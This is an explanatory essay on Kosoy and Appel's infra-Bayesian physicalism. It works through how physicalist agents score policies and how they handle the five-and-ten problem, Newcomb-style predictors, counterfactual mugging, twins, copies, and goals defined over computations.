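*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states that physicalist agents use functional decision theory, and adds that a version based on causes would be more complicated because it would have to define "time" and "cause". The description is accurate in that the agent chooses its program's output, not just the movement of one body. But under the fair definition, this choice does not apply everywhere the program runs.

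### The loss of a policy

With these pieces, Kosoy and Appel define the loss of a policy π for an agent with the prior ζ:

L_pol(π, ζ) = ( Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_{C^π_fair} )(L).

The agent evaluates the formula in three steps.

- Apply the bridge transform to every hypothesis Θᵢ, discard its physical states, and average the results with the weights ζ(i). This gives Br(ζ ⋉ Θ), a belief about pairs (y, α).
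- Keep only the contributions that put all their weight on pairs in C^π_fair.
- Find the highest expected loss that any of the remaining contributions gives. The loss function L assigns a loss to each pair (y, α), so it depends on which programs run and on what they return.

The agent then picks the policy that makes this number smallest. Because the averaging comes after the transform, the result is the same as finding the worst case under each hypothesis separately and then averaging using the prior's weights.

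Kosoy told Filan that the middle step is a logical conjunction, the "and" of two beliefs. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent already uses this operation whenever it considers taking an action. She therefore thinks that infra-Bayesianism already supplies a notion of logical counterfactual, and that the work in physicalism is to choose the right set to take the conjunction with.

### The five and the ten again

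The five-and-ten problem needs only the empty history, and G returns either 5 or 10. Suppose taking the five gives a loss of 0.7 and taking the ten gives a loss of 0.2. There are two physical states, "the agent holds the five" and "the agent holds the ten". The agent is totally uncertain about its own output but knows it will hold whichever bill G returns, so Θ contains every contribution on the pairs (5, holds the five) and (10, holds the ten).

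Each physical state goes with only one output, so α is {5} or {10}, and the world runs G. To evaluate the five, the agent discards every contribution that gives weight to the output 10. The worst remaining contribution puts a weight of 1 on 5, for a loss of 0.7. The same procedure gives the ten a loss of 0.2, so the agent takes the ten. These are the true losses of both options. The agent did not need to prove anything about the option it rejected, or to assume anything false, because Θ already contained the contributions for both outputs.

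Now suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five. Θ then contains only contributions on the pair (5, holds the five). The five still gets a loss of 0.7. But when the agent evaluates the ten, only the empty contribution is left, which has an expected loss of 0. The agent therefore takes the ten, so its belief was false.

The Nirvana convention gives the best possible score to an option that never happens. In the spurious proof, the material conditional instead let the agent assign the worst payoff to such an option, which kept it from ever taking the ten.

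If the agent is sure that it will take the ten, that belief makes itself false in the same way. The table shows the scores for four beliefs.

| What the agent believes about G | Loss of the five | Loss of the ten | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns 5 or 10, with no probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | the ten |
| It certainly returns 5 | 0.7 | 0 | the ten |
| It certainly returns 10 | 0 | 0.2 | the five |
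| It returns 10 with probability 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | the five |

An agent that is certain it will take the sensible option takes the other one. Assigning a single probability to its own choice does not help much, because each option's loss shrinks with the probability of taking it. If p is the agent's probability of taking the five, the two losses are 0.7p and 0.2(1 − p), so the agent takes the five whenever p is below 2/9. Knightian uncertainty about its own choice protects the agent from this mistake. Kosoy has said that without this uncertainty, most policies lead to Nirvana and the comparison becomes meaningless.

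The definitions do not guarantee this uncertainty. Under the 2025 revision, a hypothesis can be certain of a program's output only if the world runs that program. The world runs G in this example, so a hypothesis can be certain of G's output. The prior therefore has to give such hypotheses too little weight to change the agent's choice. If a hypothesis certain that the output is 10 has weight w and the open hypothesis has the rest, taking the five has a loss of 0.7(1 − w) and taking the ten has a loss of 0.2. The agent then wrongly takes the five only if w is above 5/7, about 0.71.

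The weight is probably low. A hypothesis that fixes the output of G must specify G among all programs, which takes about as many bits as G's source code. A shorter hypothesis might determine each program's output by running that program. But G evaluates its hypotheses before it answers, so the hypothesis would run G, which would evaluate the hypothesis, and so on without end. In an earlier interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gave a similar reason why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself, describing the attempt as "a sort of infinite loop".

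### How the agent gets its own source code

The agent gets its own source code by quining. The following instruction shows how this works: *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Applying it to the words in quotation marks reproduces the whole instruction. A program can reproduce its own source code in the same way and use it in a calculation instead of printing it.

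A physicalist agent can have its own code without knowing what the code returns. Unlike a standard Bayesian agent, it can look up which entry in Γ is its own and still be completely uncertain about that entry's value. It determines the value only by finishing the calculation of L_pol, and it does not add the answer to Θ.

People do not know their own source code, if they have one, but Kosoy does not consider this an obstacle to the theory. Someone who wants to follow it can run a procedure that refers to itself by quining and uses their own prior and goals. Someone who only wants to assess an agent must know the agent's code, but the agent itself does not need to know it. Kosoy pointed out that more than one self-referring program can fit the same description, so the theory may recommend more than one way of acting.

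#### Physicalist intelligence

L_pol compares policies for a fixed G, although in reality G's code determines its policy. To compare programs, Kosoy and Appel define a measure they call physicalist intelligence:

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ} [ L_pol(G, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(G, G*, ζ) ].

Here G* is the policy that the program actually carries out, and ξ is a probability distribution over the policies used for comparison, for example one that favours simple policies. The formula measures how rarely a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as G*. With logarithms to base 2, a program has 10 bits of intelligence if only one in 1,024 policies drawn from ξ does at least as well. In the five-and-ten problem, with both policies equally likely under ξ and total uncertainty about G, a program that takes the ten has 1 bit and one that takes the five has none.

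L_pol now takes the code of G as an extra input because the fair counterfactual refers to what G returns, and so does the loss function if the agent is selfish. "My own happiness", unlike "Alice's happiness", means something different for each program.

AIXI is defined as the agent that does best by Hutter's criterion. Kosoy and Appel found no obvious physicalist equivalent. No program can have infinite intelligence if ξ gives its policy G* any weight, because a random draw from ξ then has some chance of producing G*. The program's intelligence g is therefore at most −log ξ(G*). With a simplicity prior for ξ, a policy that takes n bits to describe has at most about n bits of intelligence.

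For uncomputable agents like AIXI, g isn't defined. Kosoy and Appel considered allowing agents that can use a different program for each size of problem. Such an agent's policy would have to be the best one by the standard that its own code sets, but changing the code to carry out the best policy also changes the standard. They saw no obvious way to show that any agent meets its own standard.

They expect computable agents to exist at any finite level of intelligence. Such an agent would obtain its own code by quining, then search by brute force for a policy whose loss is within a small ε of the lowest possible. In 2021 they had not proved this, but they thought a proof should be possible once someone had written out a version of the theory without a time limit.

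### Agents that do have a boundary

Some agents are separate from their environment, at least approximately, like a program that plays chess over a cable. A theory of agents without a boundary should give the ordinary answer for them. Kosoy and Appel proved that infra-Bayesian physicalism does so for a large class of cases.

The translation into a physicalist hypothesis starts from a Cartesian description W, which gives, for each policy, an infra-Bayesian belief about the resulting destinies. W has to be causal, meaning that what the environment does depends only on the actions the agent actually takes. The translation uses the destinies as the physical states and combines total uncertainty about G's policy with what W implies for each policy.

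In the example with the light, suppose a fair coin determines the colour. The agent's policy is to go left, then right if the light is red and left if it is green. The destiny (left, red, right) has a loss of 0.1, and (left, green, left) has a loss of 0.5. A Cartesian agent expects a loss of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The physicalist calculation can start from the destiny (left, red, right). Of the 32 policies, 8 fit this destiny, namely those that go left at the start and right after (left, red), and these 8 make up the largest possible α. They agree on two of G's five answers and leave the other three open. The world therefore runs G on the two histories that occurred, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think that it runs G on the others. The same is true of the green case. Kosoy and Appel's physicalized loss function translates the losses of destinies into losses that depend on which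 programs run. With these losses, the policy again gets 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Corollary 4.3 states the general result that if W is causal and its predictions about the computer are consistent with the policy, the physicalist loss of every policy equals its Cartesian loss, so both agents rank all policies the same way. In this version, the computer can at most simulate the agent itself, and the assumptions restrict those simulations to histories the agent has actually been through.

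Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent with a general computer. W also includes beliefs about programs unrelated to the agent, and those beliefs must not depend on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform lies between two extremes, without calculating it exactly. The world runs all the unrelated programs at one extreme and need not run any of them at the other. The set of the agent's own decisions that run is the same at both extremes, and a selfish agent's loss depends only on that set.

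These proofs show that the theory still works in familiar cases, so they are little evidence of how it handles the cases it was built for. They also don't support the fair counterfactual over the naive one. In the example with the light, both give 0.3 because nobody runs G on a history that did not happen. The results don't cover environments in which a predictor simulates the agent in situations that never arise, because such environments are not causal in this sense.

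### Has the problem only moved?

The agent gave the ten a loss of 0.2 because Θ paired the output 10 with holding the ten. A hypothesis that paired the output 10 with an empty hand would give the ten a loss of 1, and the agent would take the five. No definition excludes this hypothesis, under which taking the ten yields nothing, as the spurious proof led the agent to believe. The search for logical counterfactuals was meant to settle what would happen if the program returned 10. Here the answer comes from Θ, so one could object that the theory has moved the problem to the choice of hypothesis without solving it.

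The objection also applies to programs related to G. An exact copy of the agent uses the same entry in Γ, so its output changes along with the agent's. A program that has different code but always behaves the same way has its own entry, which is connected to the agent's only if Θ connects them.

Filan asked Kosoy how much work it takes to specify the links between physics and programs. She answered that the agent starts with an uninformative prior that allows any link or none, and evidence narrows it down. The actions its policy prescribes after a given history depend mostly on the hypotheses that fit that history, even though the agent does not revise Θ.

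Suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that taking the ten leaves it with nothing, a loss of 1, and weight 1 − w to the true hypothesis. If it chooses only once, the ten has an expected loss of 0.2(1 − w) + w, which is below the five's loss of 0.7 when w is less than 0.625. If w is larger than that, the agent takes the five. What it then observes fits both hypotheses equally well, so it never discovers its mistake.

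If the agent faces the same choice 100 times, it can compare always taking the five with trying the ten once and continuing only if it pays. Always taking the five gives a total loss of 70. The trial policy gives a loss of 20 if the ten pays and 70.3 if it doesn't, so it is better unless w is above about 0.994. An agent choosing a policy for all 100 rounds will test its belief about the ten unless it is almost certain that the ten won't pay, whereas the logical inductor in the same problem could go on taking the five forever. An ordinary Bayesian who planned ahead would experiment for the same reason, provided its beliefs about its own choices did not stop it.

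This reply doesn't always work, because some mistakes can't be undone. If the pessimistic hypothesis is instead that taking the ten once makes the agent lose 1 in every later round too, the threshold returns to 0.625 no matter how many rounds there are. Researchers call such actions traps. Kosoy has since written that traps make it impossible in general to learn about the physical world. She has concentrated on learning about the outputs of programs, which she considers possible in the limit if the agent has enough computing power and can ignore the side effects of computing.

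In 2021, Kosoy and Appel expected that, in cases without traps, an agent that can run an experiment revealing the true hypothesis at little loss should have low regret, meaning it does almost as well as the best policy. They hoped such a theorem would also show whether Definition 1.5 is the right one. They had not proved it, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest gap in the theory. It is reasonable to answer that Θ is learned when choices are repeated and stakes are modest, but no theorem yet supports this answer for physicalist agents.

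How much this matters depends partly on what one expects from a theory of counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski recalls that he long rejected proposals because they did not identify the correct counterfactuals, but gradually realised that his colleague Sam Eisenstat did not think this necessary. Demski compares this to inventing the axioms of probability, where worrying too much about which beliefs are objectively correct in each situation would lead someone astray. If Demski is right, it is not a problem that Θ contains the agent's opinions about what would follow from each output, as long as the theory explains how to reason with them and improve them.

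Demski had a different complaint about infra-Bayesianism, which he and Kosoy discussed in the comments on that post before the physicalist theory appeared. He argued that a meaningful solution to the Troll Bridge problem requires an agent that respects logic, meaning it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove within some length and 0 to whatever it can refute. Infra-Bayesian agents do not do this. Kosoy asked for a simple scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail as a result.

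Demski had none, and he did not want to claim that the agent was defective. He could not even construct an interesting version of the problem for it. With an ordinary reinforcement learner, the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a random experiment, but he found this too far from the original problem. He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cope with the troll, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that did badly on the bridge. But this would not show what the correct reasoning is. He expected a highly capable agent to use logic somewhere inside, even if this is not visible in its learning algorithm, and he wanted to understand how that reasoning avoids the trap.

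Kosoy judges rules for belief by whether they help an agent achieve its goals, so a learner with good guarantees would satisfy her without an account of this kind. The physicalist agent can also cross the bridge for a bad reason. Under a hypothesis in which the agent is certain to stay put, crossing has a loss of 0, and a troll could punish the agent for crossing on that basis. Kosoy suggested studying the Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of what is provable, but said she did not know what the result would be.

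## Predictors, simulations and copies

Infra-Bayesianism already has an answer to Newcomb's problem. It uses the Nirvana convention, which makes a wrong prediction so good for the agent that it can't be the worst case. A physicalist agent reaches the same answer from a description of the world that includes the predictor.

Let G make a single decision, so Γ has two elements, "G takes one box" and "G takes both". A physical state records what the predictor expected and what the agent then took, which gives four states. The loss is again the share of $1,001,000 that the agent does not get.

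| Predicted | Taken | Output of G that goes with this state | Payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One box | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Both | Both | Both | $1,000 | 0.999 |
| One box | Both | None | $1,001,000 | 0 |
| Both | One box | None | $0 | 1 |

If the predictor works by running G, the prediction and the act both match G's output. Θ then contains every contribution on the pairs in the first two rows. Each of these states is paired with only one output, so the world runs G. To evaluate taking one box, the agent keeps the contributions in which G takes one box, and the worst of them has a loss of 0.001. Taking both boxes has a loss of 0.999, so the agent takes one box.

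The predictor's computer and the agent's body run the same program, and Γ has only one entry for it, so the agent cannot suppose that one run came out differently from the other. The third row makes it tempting to argue that the boxes are already full or empty, so the agent should take both and gain the extra $1,000, but that argument requires the two runs to differ.

### A predictor that makes mistakes

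Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whatever G returns. The loss has to depend on which programs run, so suppose also that the agent sees its winnings and then acts once more. The world then runs G on a history that includes the amount won. Taking one box has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101, and taking both has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.899. The agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time.

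Now suppose the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty and then never makes the offer. The prediction is the only physical trace of G. The box is full with probability 0.9 if G takes one box and 0.1 if G takes both, so the total variation distance is

d = ½ (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8.

The result for programs with two outputs implies that the world runs G with probability at least 0.8. A predictor that runs G with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin would have the same accuracy, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The bridge transform does not distinguish that predictor from an equally accurate psychologist who has never seen the code. Filan asked Kosoy whether the theory could count a program as running when someone only reasons about it. This calculation suggests that it does, to the extent that the reasoning gets the output right. A selfish agent would have to accept that it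 probably exists in this world, although nobody built it there.

### Paying the mugger

The 2025 revision claims that physicalist agents use functional decision theory. Kosoy made a weaker claim about infra-Bayesianism in general, qualifying it with "more or less". Newcomb's problem is a weak test of the revision's claim, because evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the rest of the world, also recommends taking one box.

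Kosoy described a harder test to Filan in 2021, called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. An agent that pays when asked gains $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 on average, and one that refuses gains nothing. Causal and evidential decision theory both refuse, because by the time the agent is asked, it can no longer get the $1,000,000. Before the toss, both would commit to paying if they could.

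The physicalist agent pays if it cares about the money itself. When the coin lands tails, the predictor runs G on a record in which it landed heads. Only the last observation in that record is false, and the fair counterfactual still requires G to follow the policy on that record. The agent therefore evaluates "pay when asked" by its outcomes under both heads and tails, and the million outweighs the $100.

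### Boxes the agent can see into

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the box full. An agent looking at a full box knows that taking both would give it $1,000 more. Even so, an agent following functional decision theory takes only the large box, because agents that would take both never find the large box full.

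An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent has trouble here. Its simplest hypotheses are sets of distributions over destinies, without any record of what policy the predictor expected, and the agent affects the world only by contradicting destinies. Appel worked out when such a description is enough. Let W(π) be the belief about destinies when the predictor expects the policy π, and let χ_π′ be 1 for destinies that fit the policy π′ and 0 for the rest. The problem is pseudocausal if, for all policies π and π′ and every loss function L between 0 and 1,

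E_W(π)[χ_π′ · L] ≤ E_W(π′)[L].

The left side is the loss of an agent that follows π′ while the predictor expects π, and that reaches Nirvana whenever its actions reveal the mistake. The right side is the agent's loss when the predictor correctly expects π′. Under this condition, a wrong prediction never gives the agent a greater loss than a correct one.

The original Newcomb's problem meets the condition, because the agent's action immediately reveals any misprediction. The transparent version does not, because two policies can act the same when the large box is empty and differently when it is full. For example, both policies might take both boxes when the large one is empty, but when it is full, the first takes only the large box and the second takes both.

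Suppose the predictor expects the second policy and the agent follows the first. The box is empty, the agent takes both boxes, and nothing it does contradicts the prediction. Its loss is 0.999, although a correct prediction would have given it a loss of 0.001. If the hypothesis records only destinies, both policies score 0.999, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first.

Appel also defined a weaker condition that depends on a number x between 0 and 1. When each W(π) is a single distribution, the probability that the agent exposes a misprediction must be at least x times the total variation distance between what happens after the misprediction and what would have happened after a correct prediction. Under this condition, a description by destinies alone gives every policy the right score if every real outcome has a loss of at least 1 − x.

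In counterfactual mugging, the agent exposes a misprediction whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time. The distance is 1, so x can be 0.5. With transparent boxes, the probability of exposure is 0, so no positive x works. If the predictor filled the box by accident in 1% of the cases where it should have left it empty, x could be 0.01. Nirvana would then have to be about a hundred times as far from the worst outcome as the best real outcome is.

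A physicalist hypothesis avoids this restriction because it pairs each physical state with the outputs of G on every history, including histories that never occur. For the transparent boxes, Γ has an entry for what G does on seeing a full box and another for an empty box. Θ pairs "G would take only the full box" with a full box. The fair counterfactual makes G follow the policy on both histories, since neither contains an earlier choice the agent might have made differently. The policy of taking only the full box gets a loss of 0.001 and the policy of taking both boxes gets 0.999, so an agent that cares about the money itself takes one box.

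Kosoy and Appel left open whether their proof of agreement with the Cartesian theory extends from causal environments to some pseudocausal ones, and how pseudocausality relates to the fair counterfactual.

### Records of things the agent never did

The theory differs from functional decision theory when a predictor tests how the agent would act after a past it did not have. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors. The right door always has $1,000 behind it. The left door has $1,000,000 behind it if the agent would have said "thank you" after going right, and nothing otherwise. The predictor checks this by running G on a record in which the agent went right.

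Saying "thank you" doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. An agent that follows functional decision theory goes left, has a policy of saying "thank you" on the right, and gets the million.

If a physicalist policy starts on the left, the predictor's record is false, so the fair counterfactual does not constrain what G does with it. If the hypothesis leaves G's output open, the worst case is that G outputs nothing and the room behind the left door is empty. The loss, as a share of $1,000,000, is then 1 on the left and 0.999 on the right, so the agent goes right and takes the $1,000.

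Kosoy explained to Filan that the theory requires the agent's memories to be continuous logically, not physically. Sleep or a general anaesthetic does not break this continuity, because the memories resume where they stopped. It also does not matter where the world ran the earlier steps, so a simulation that starts in the middle of a life still counts if the agent really lived through the beginning.

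The agent gives up $999,000 here so that it can trust its memory. That is a reasonable trade in contrived cases like the two doors, but it means that the claim that the agent uses functional decision theory is too strong. It does what that theory recommends when predictors consult the agent about situations it could reach by its own choices.

### Being the simulation

A selfish agent departs from functional decision theory in another way, because it counts the experiences of its simulated copies as its own. Kosoy and Appel noted that an agent simulated in a situation that never really occurs can incur the loss assigned to that situation. Their loss function for selfish agents uses the loss of the best-off copy and assumes the worst about anything a copy does not live to see.

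In the transparent-box problem, suppose first that the loss depends only on the boxes the agent sees and what it takes. The predictor tests the agent by running G on a full box. If the policy is to take both boxes, the simulated copy sees $1,001,000 and takes all of it, for a loss of 0. The real agent finds an empty box and gets only $1,000, but the better-off copy determines the loss. A policy of taking one box has a loss of 0.001, so this selfish agent takes both.

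Now suppose that the loss depends on the money the agent sees afterwards, and that the predictor stops the simulation once it has its answer. The simulated copy never sees any money, so the loss function assigns it the worst loss, 1. The loss of taking both boxes is therefore the real agent's, 0.999, and taking one box wins again with a loss of 0.001.

So the choice depends on when the predictor switches off its simulation, which is hard to defend as a principle of rational choice. Kosoy and Appel call the effect an artifact and expect that agents with less selfish goals can avoid it. They suggest a loss function that counts only copies in the world outside the simulation. Their other suggestion relies on simulations stopping early, so it helps only if predictors do stop them early.

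### A twin with different code

Two programs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each choosing to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The agent's loss is 0.25 if both cooperate and 0.75 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0 and the cooperator loses 1. When the other player is an exact copy, both use the same entry in Γ, and the agent cooperates.

If the other player is a twin with different code and its own entry T, the agent's choice depends on how its hypothesis connects T to G.

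| Belief about the twin | Loss if the agent cooperates | Loss if it defects | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T always returns what G returns | 0.25 | 0.75 | cooperates |
| T could return anything | 1 | 0.75 | defects |
| T matches G with probability 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 | cooperates |
| T matches G with probability 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | defects |
| T matches G with probability 0.6 or more | 0.55 | 0.75 | cooperates |

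In the first row the programs are logically equivalent and the hypothesis includes this fact. Γ still has a separate entry for T, but Kosoy and Appel proved that dropping a program does not change the result if the agent can work out its output from the others. A world that runs T therefore also runs G. If someone had built only the twin, the agent would count itself as existing in that world and would choose as if it controlled the twin's move. Equivalence has no such effect if the agent does not know about it, so in the second row the agent might never cooperate even if the twin is equivalent.

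The third and fourth rows cover twins that are similar but not identical. Demski and Garrabrant wanted the agent's control to decrease as the logical correlation weakens, and here it does. The agent cooperates if the probability of a match is above 2/3. As with the digit of π, an exact probability has a side effect. Apart from missing weight, the world counts as running T wherever it runs G, even if nobody has built the twin.

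In the last row, the agent knows less than in the fourth row, yet it cooperates. The rule judges each option by its own worst case, which is a twin that matches only 60% of the time if the agent cooperates, and a twin that always matches if it defects.

The theory cannot produce the probability that two programs agree. It has no measure of how similar they are, and shared code is a poor guide because changing a single symbol can reverse every answer. The probability has to come from the prior or from experience. An agent with a computer could run both programs on other decisions and count how often they agree, if it assumes that this decision is like the others.

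Kosoy told Filan that she did not yet have a good solution for games in which the players can read each other's code, but she expected that a solution could be found with ordinary Cartesian agents. She thought physicalism would matter for acausal bargaining, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other. In her example, one agent likes apples but lives in a universe better suited to bananas, and another has the opposite problem. If each cares about fruit in the other's universe, both gain if each grows what the other likes. To take part, an agent needs to know which other agents might exist and how much weight to give their universes, which are questions about its prior.

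### Counting copies

Filan also asked about worlds with different numbers of identical observers. If one hypothesis implies one person exactly like him and another implies ten, some philosophers consider the hypotheses equally likely after he finds that he exists, and others consider the second ten times as likely. The number makes no difference to a physicalist agent, because its loss depends only on the computational universe and on α, and α is the same whether the world runs G on a given history once or ten times.

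Kosoy doubts that the number of copies has a definite meaning. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, and they still do if someone moves them into the same room. She sees no clear line between these cases and a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors caused by cosmic rays, or one with thicker wires.

The number of copies can still matter indirectly. If each of ten attempts to build the agent succeeds independently with probability 0.1, the world runs it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, compared with 0.1 for a single attempt. Copies with different histories also count separately. Under some hypotheses, the world runs G both on "I enter a red room" and on "I enter a green room", and the agent's policy then has to cover both.

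To see how such hypotheses affect a choice, suppose a selfish agent can press button a or button b and cares about what it sees next. It considers three hypotheses:

- With weight 0.5, the world does not contain the agent at all. The loss is 1 whichever button the policy names.
- With weight 0.4, the world is so large that it runs G on every possible observation after either button. Some copy always sees the best outcome, so the loss is 0 for both buttons.
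- With weight 0.1, the world contains one copy, which loses 0.2 by pressing a and 0.7 by pressing b.

Button a has a total loss of 0.5 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.52, and b has 0.5 + 0 + 0.07 = 0.57. The difference comes entirely from the third hypothesis, so the agent behaves as if it were certain that the world contains a single copy of it. Kosoy and Appel point out that hypotheses with too many copies of the agent to predict anything usually don't affect the choice, because under them every outcome happens whatever the agent does.

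This neatly answers the worry that evidence would be useless in a vast universe where every observation occurs somewhere, but it relies on the agent caring about its best-off copy. An agent that wanted all its copies to do well would still care which button they press in the large world.

### The anthropic trilemma

Yudkowsky's anthropic trilemma is a puzzle about what to expect when minds can be copied. Someone could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be copied many times if he wins. Most of the people who remember buying the ticket would remember winning, so should he expect to win?

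Kosoy has argued that infra-Bayesianism answers this, using ordinary learning agents instead of physicalist ones. She imagines a population of robots that the environment can duplicate, and asks what a robot picked at random will remember. Suppose a robot in state A always moves to state B, while a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B. If the population starts as one robot in A, half the robots remember the sequence A, B, A after two steps. After three steps, only a third have memories that begin this way, so no single probability distribution over histories gives both fractions.

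In this example the frequencies converge, and Kosoy found that an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis can describe such a population in the long run, but only if the robots have no choices to make. Suppose instead that a robot can choose among three actions. The first tosses a coin that sends it to a red or a green room with equal probability, the second duplicates every robot in a red room, and the third duplicates every robot in a green room.

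If the robots always toss and then duplicate the reds, a randomly chosen robot has a two-thirds chance of remembering red. If they duplicate the greens instead, the chance is one third. The apparent probability of red therefore depends on what the robots do after the toss, much as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem depend on a later choice.

Kosoy's solution is a hypothesis with Knightian uncertainty about a moment in time and about the robots' policy up to that moment. In it, someone simulates the population until then, picks one robot at random, and makes that robot's history come true. The agent reaches Nirvana if it departs from that history or once the chosen moment has passed. The average robot's experience fits this hypothesis at every time, so the robots can learn it if it is learnable.

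The method does not depend on how one counts copies. Even if someone gave some copies more weight than others, the average robot under that weighting would still do well. Kosoy compares the ways of counting to frames of reference in physics, none of which is the correct one.

A physicalist agent gives a different answer for a lone robot that tosses the coin once. The world runs the agent's program on the memory of a red room with probability 1/2, whatever action comes next, because copying a robot does not create a new history. The agent would therefore not expect to win the lottery by planning to copy itself.

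One answer concerns a robot picked at random from a crowd, and the other concerns which histories occur at all. Kosoy's argument guarantees that the average robot does nearly as well as the best policy under her hypothesis. She expected that no policy could achieve a higher average for the population, but had not checked.

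## Goals defined over computations, and the rule that more is never worse

In the transparent-box problem, a selfish agent's choice depended on when the predictor stopped its simulation, because the loss depends only on which programs the world runs and what they return. Kosoy and Appel had good reasons for defining goals this way, but it led them to the rule that running another program never makes things worse, which most people would reject.

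### Why the loss does not depend on physical states

A Cartesian agent's loss depends on its own actions and observations. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that people also care about things they never observe, such as the suffering of someone they will not meet. A loss function on physical states would allow for this, but each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, Φ. An agent that wants paperclips may come to believe a hypothesis whose Φ is described in terms of quantum fields, not paperclips. Its goal would then refer to things that its new picture of the world does not contain, which researchers call an ontological crisis.

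One fix is to require every hypothesis to include a translation from its own Φ into a fixed set of states that mention paperclips, but this translation is a bridge rule and brings back the problems that physicalism was meant to remove. Once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, adding that the fine-structure constant doubles when all paperclips are red takes only a few more bits, which is the same problem as in the example of the towel over the camera. The agent could also be manipulated, because someone in another universe could arrange its particles so that a very short rule extracts a picture of our world from them. The hypothesis that the agent lives in that universe would then be simpler than the true one.

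Kosoy and Appel attach value to computations because Γ is the same under every hypothesis. An agent that wants paperclips needs a theory of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and it wants the world to run the computations that simulate this theory with many paperclips in it. A selfish agent wants the world to run its own program on pleasant inputs. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an input that describes taking a nice bath and eating tasty food. An agent that cares about others can want the world to run programs that represent other people, or one large program that represents a whole society.

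A drawback is that the agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan asked about two worlds, one that follows quantum mechanics and contains a computer simulating a classical universe, and one that follows classical mechanics and contains a computer simulating a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist's loss function can't really tell them apart. It also can't encode a preference for chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. An agent that wants paperclips would be equally happy with a computer that simulates them, so it would presumably choose whichever took fewer resources. Kosoy accepts that one can find this objectionable, but she also finds it somewhat liberating, because it no longer matters whether we are a simulation.

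### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish agent starts with an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d) for each destiny d, and Kosoy and Appel translate it into a loss on pairs (y, α). Let X_yα be the set of histories the agent has experienced, each together with the action that followed. A history h with the action a belongs to X_yα if h is in H_yα, the set of histories on which the agent takes responsibility for its choices, and every computational universe in α has G(h) = a. The physicalized loss is

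L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X_yα of [ max over destinies d that begin with ha of L(d) ].

The maximum handles lives that end early by assuming the worst continuation, and the minimum handles multiple copies by counting only the best-off one.

In the earlier example, an agent moves left or right, sees a light turn red or green, and moves again. Suppose that after a first move to the left, the four possible destinies have losses of 0.1 for red then right, 0.4 for red then left, 0.5 for green then left, and 0.9 for green then right.

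| What the world runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| One copy that goes left, sees red and goes right | 0.1 |
| One copy that goes left and never chooses again | 0.9 |
| Two copies, one that sees red and goes right and one that sees green and goes left | 0.1 |

In the second row, the loss is 0.9 even if the light did turn red, because the world did not run G on that history. In the third row, the copy with a loss of 0.5 has no effect. If the world never runs G at all, there is no history to choose from, and the natural reading is that the agent gets the largest possible loss.

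Kosoy and Appel admit that this definition is somewhat arbitrary. As they wanted, it gives a single copy that lives to the end exactly its Cartesian loss.

### Gliders and diamonds

The same method works for an agent that wants something outside itself. In Kosoy and Appel's simplest example, the agent wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels across the grid.

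Here R has to include programs that calculate a cell's state from the earlier cells that could have influenced it. For a cell at step 3, those are 9 cells at step 2, 25 at step 1 and 49 at step 0. A region of the game counts as real if it contains every earlier cell that could have influenced any of its cells, and if the rules produce its states in every computational universe in α. The loss has the same form as before, with the agent taking the best region that counts as real and assuming the worst about the rest of the grid.

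This agent can pursue gliders in a universe that isn't made of cells, for example by building a computer and running the game on it.

To want diamonds, the agent needs a theory of physics that plays the role of the game's rules. It could use everyday physics and define a diamond by its hardness and chemistry, or use quantum mechanics and define one by its molecular structure. The two definitions probably agree in our universe but might not in others. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice as a matter of definition, with no right answer. The theory can be incomplete, since the agent can have Knightian uncertainty about whatever the theory leaves open. Kosoy and Appel left the case where the theory involves chance as an open problem.

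They think human preferences are not very different. Most of what people value involves other people, so one can imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" that is implicit in the brain.

### Why running more can never be worse

So far, it seems that an agent could have any goal about computations, including the goal that some program should not run. The bridge transform makes such a goal useless, because it never rules out that the program runs. An agent that judges by the worst case therefore has to assume that the program runs, whatever action it takes.

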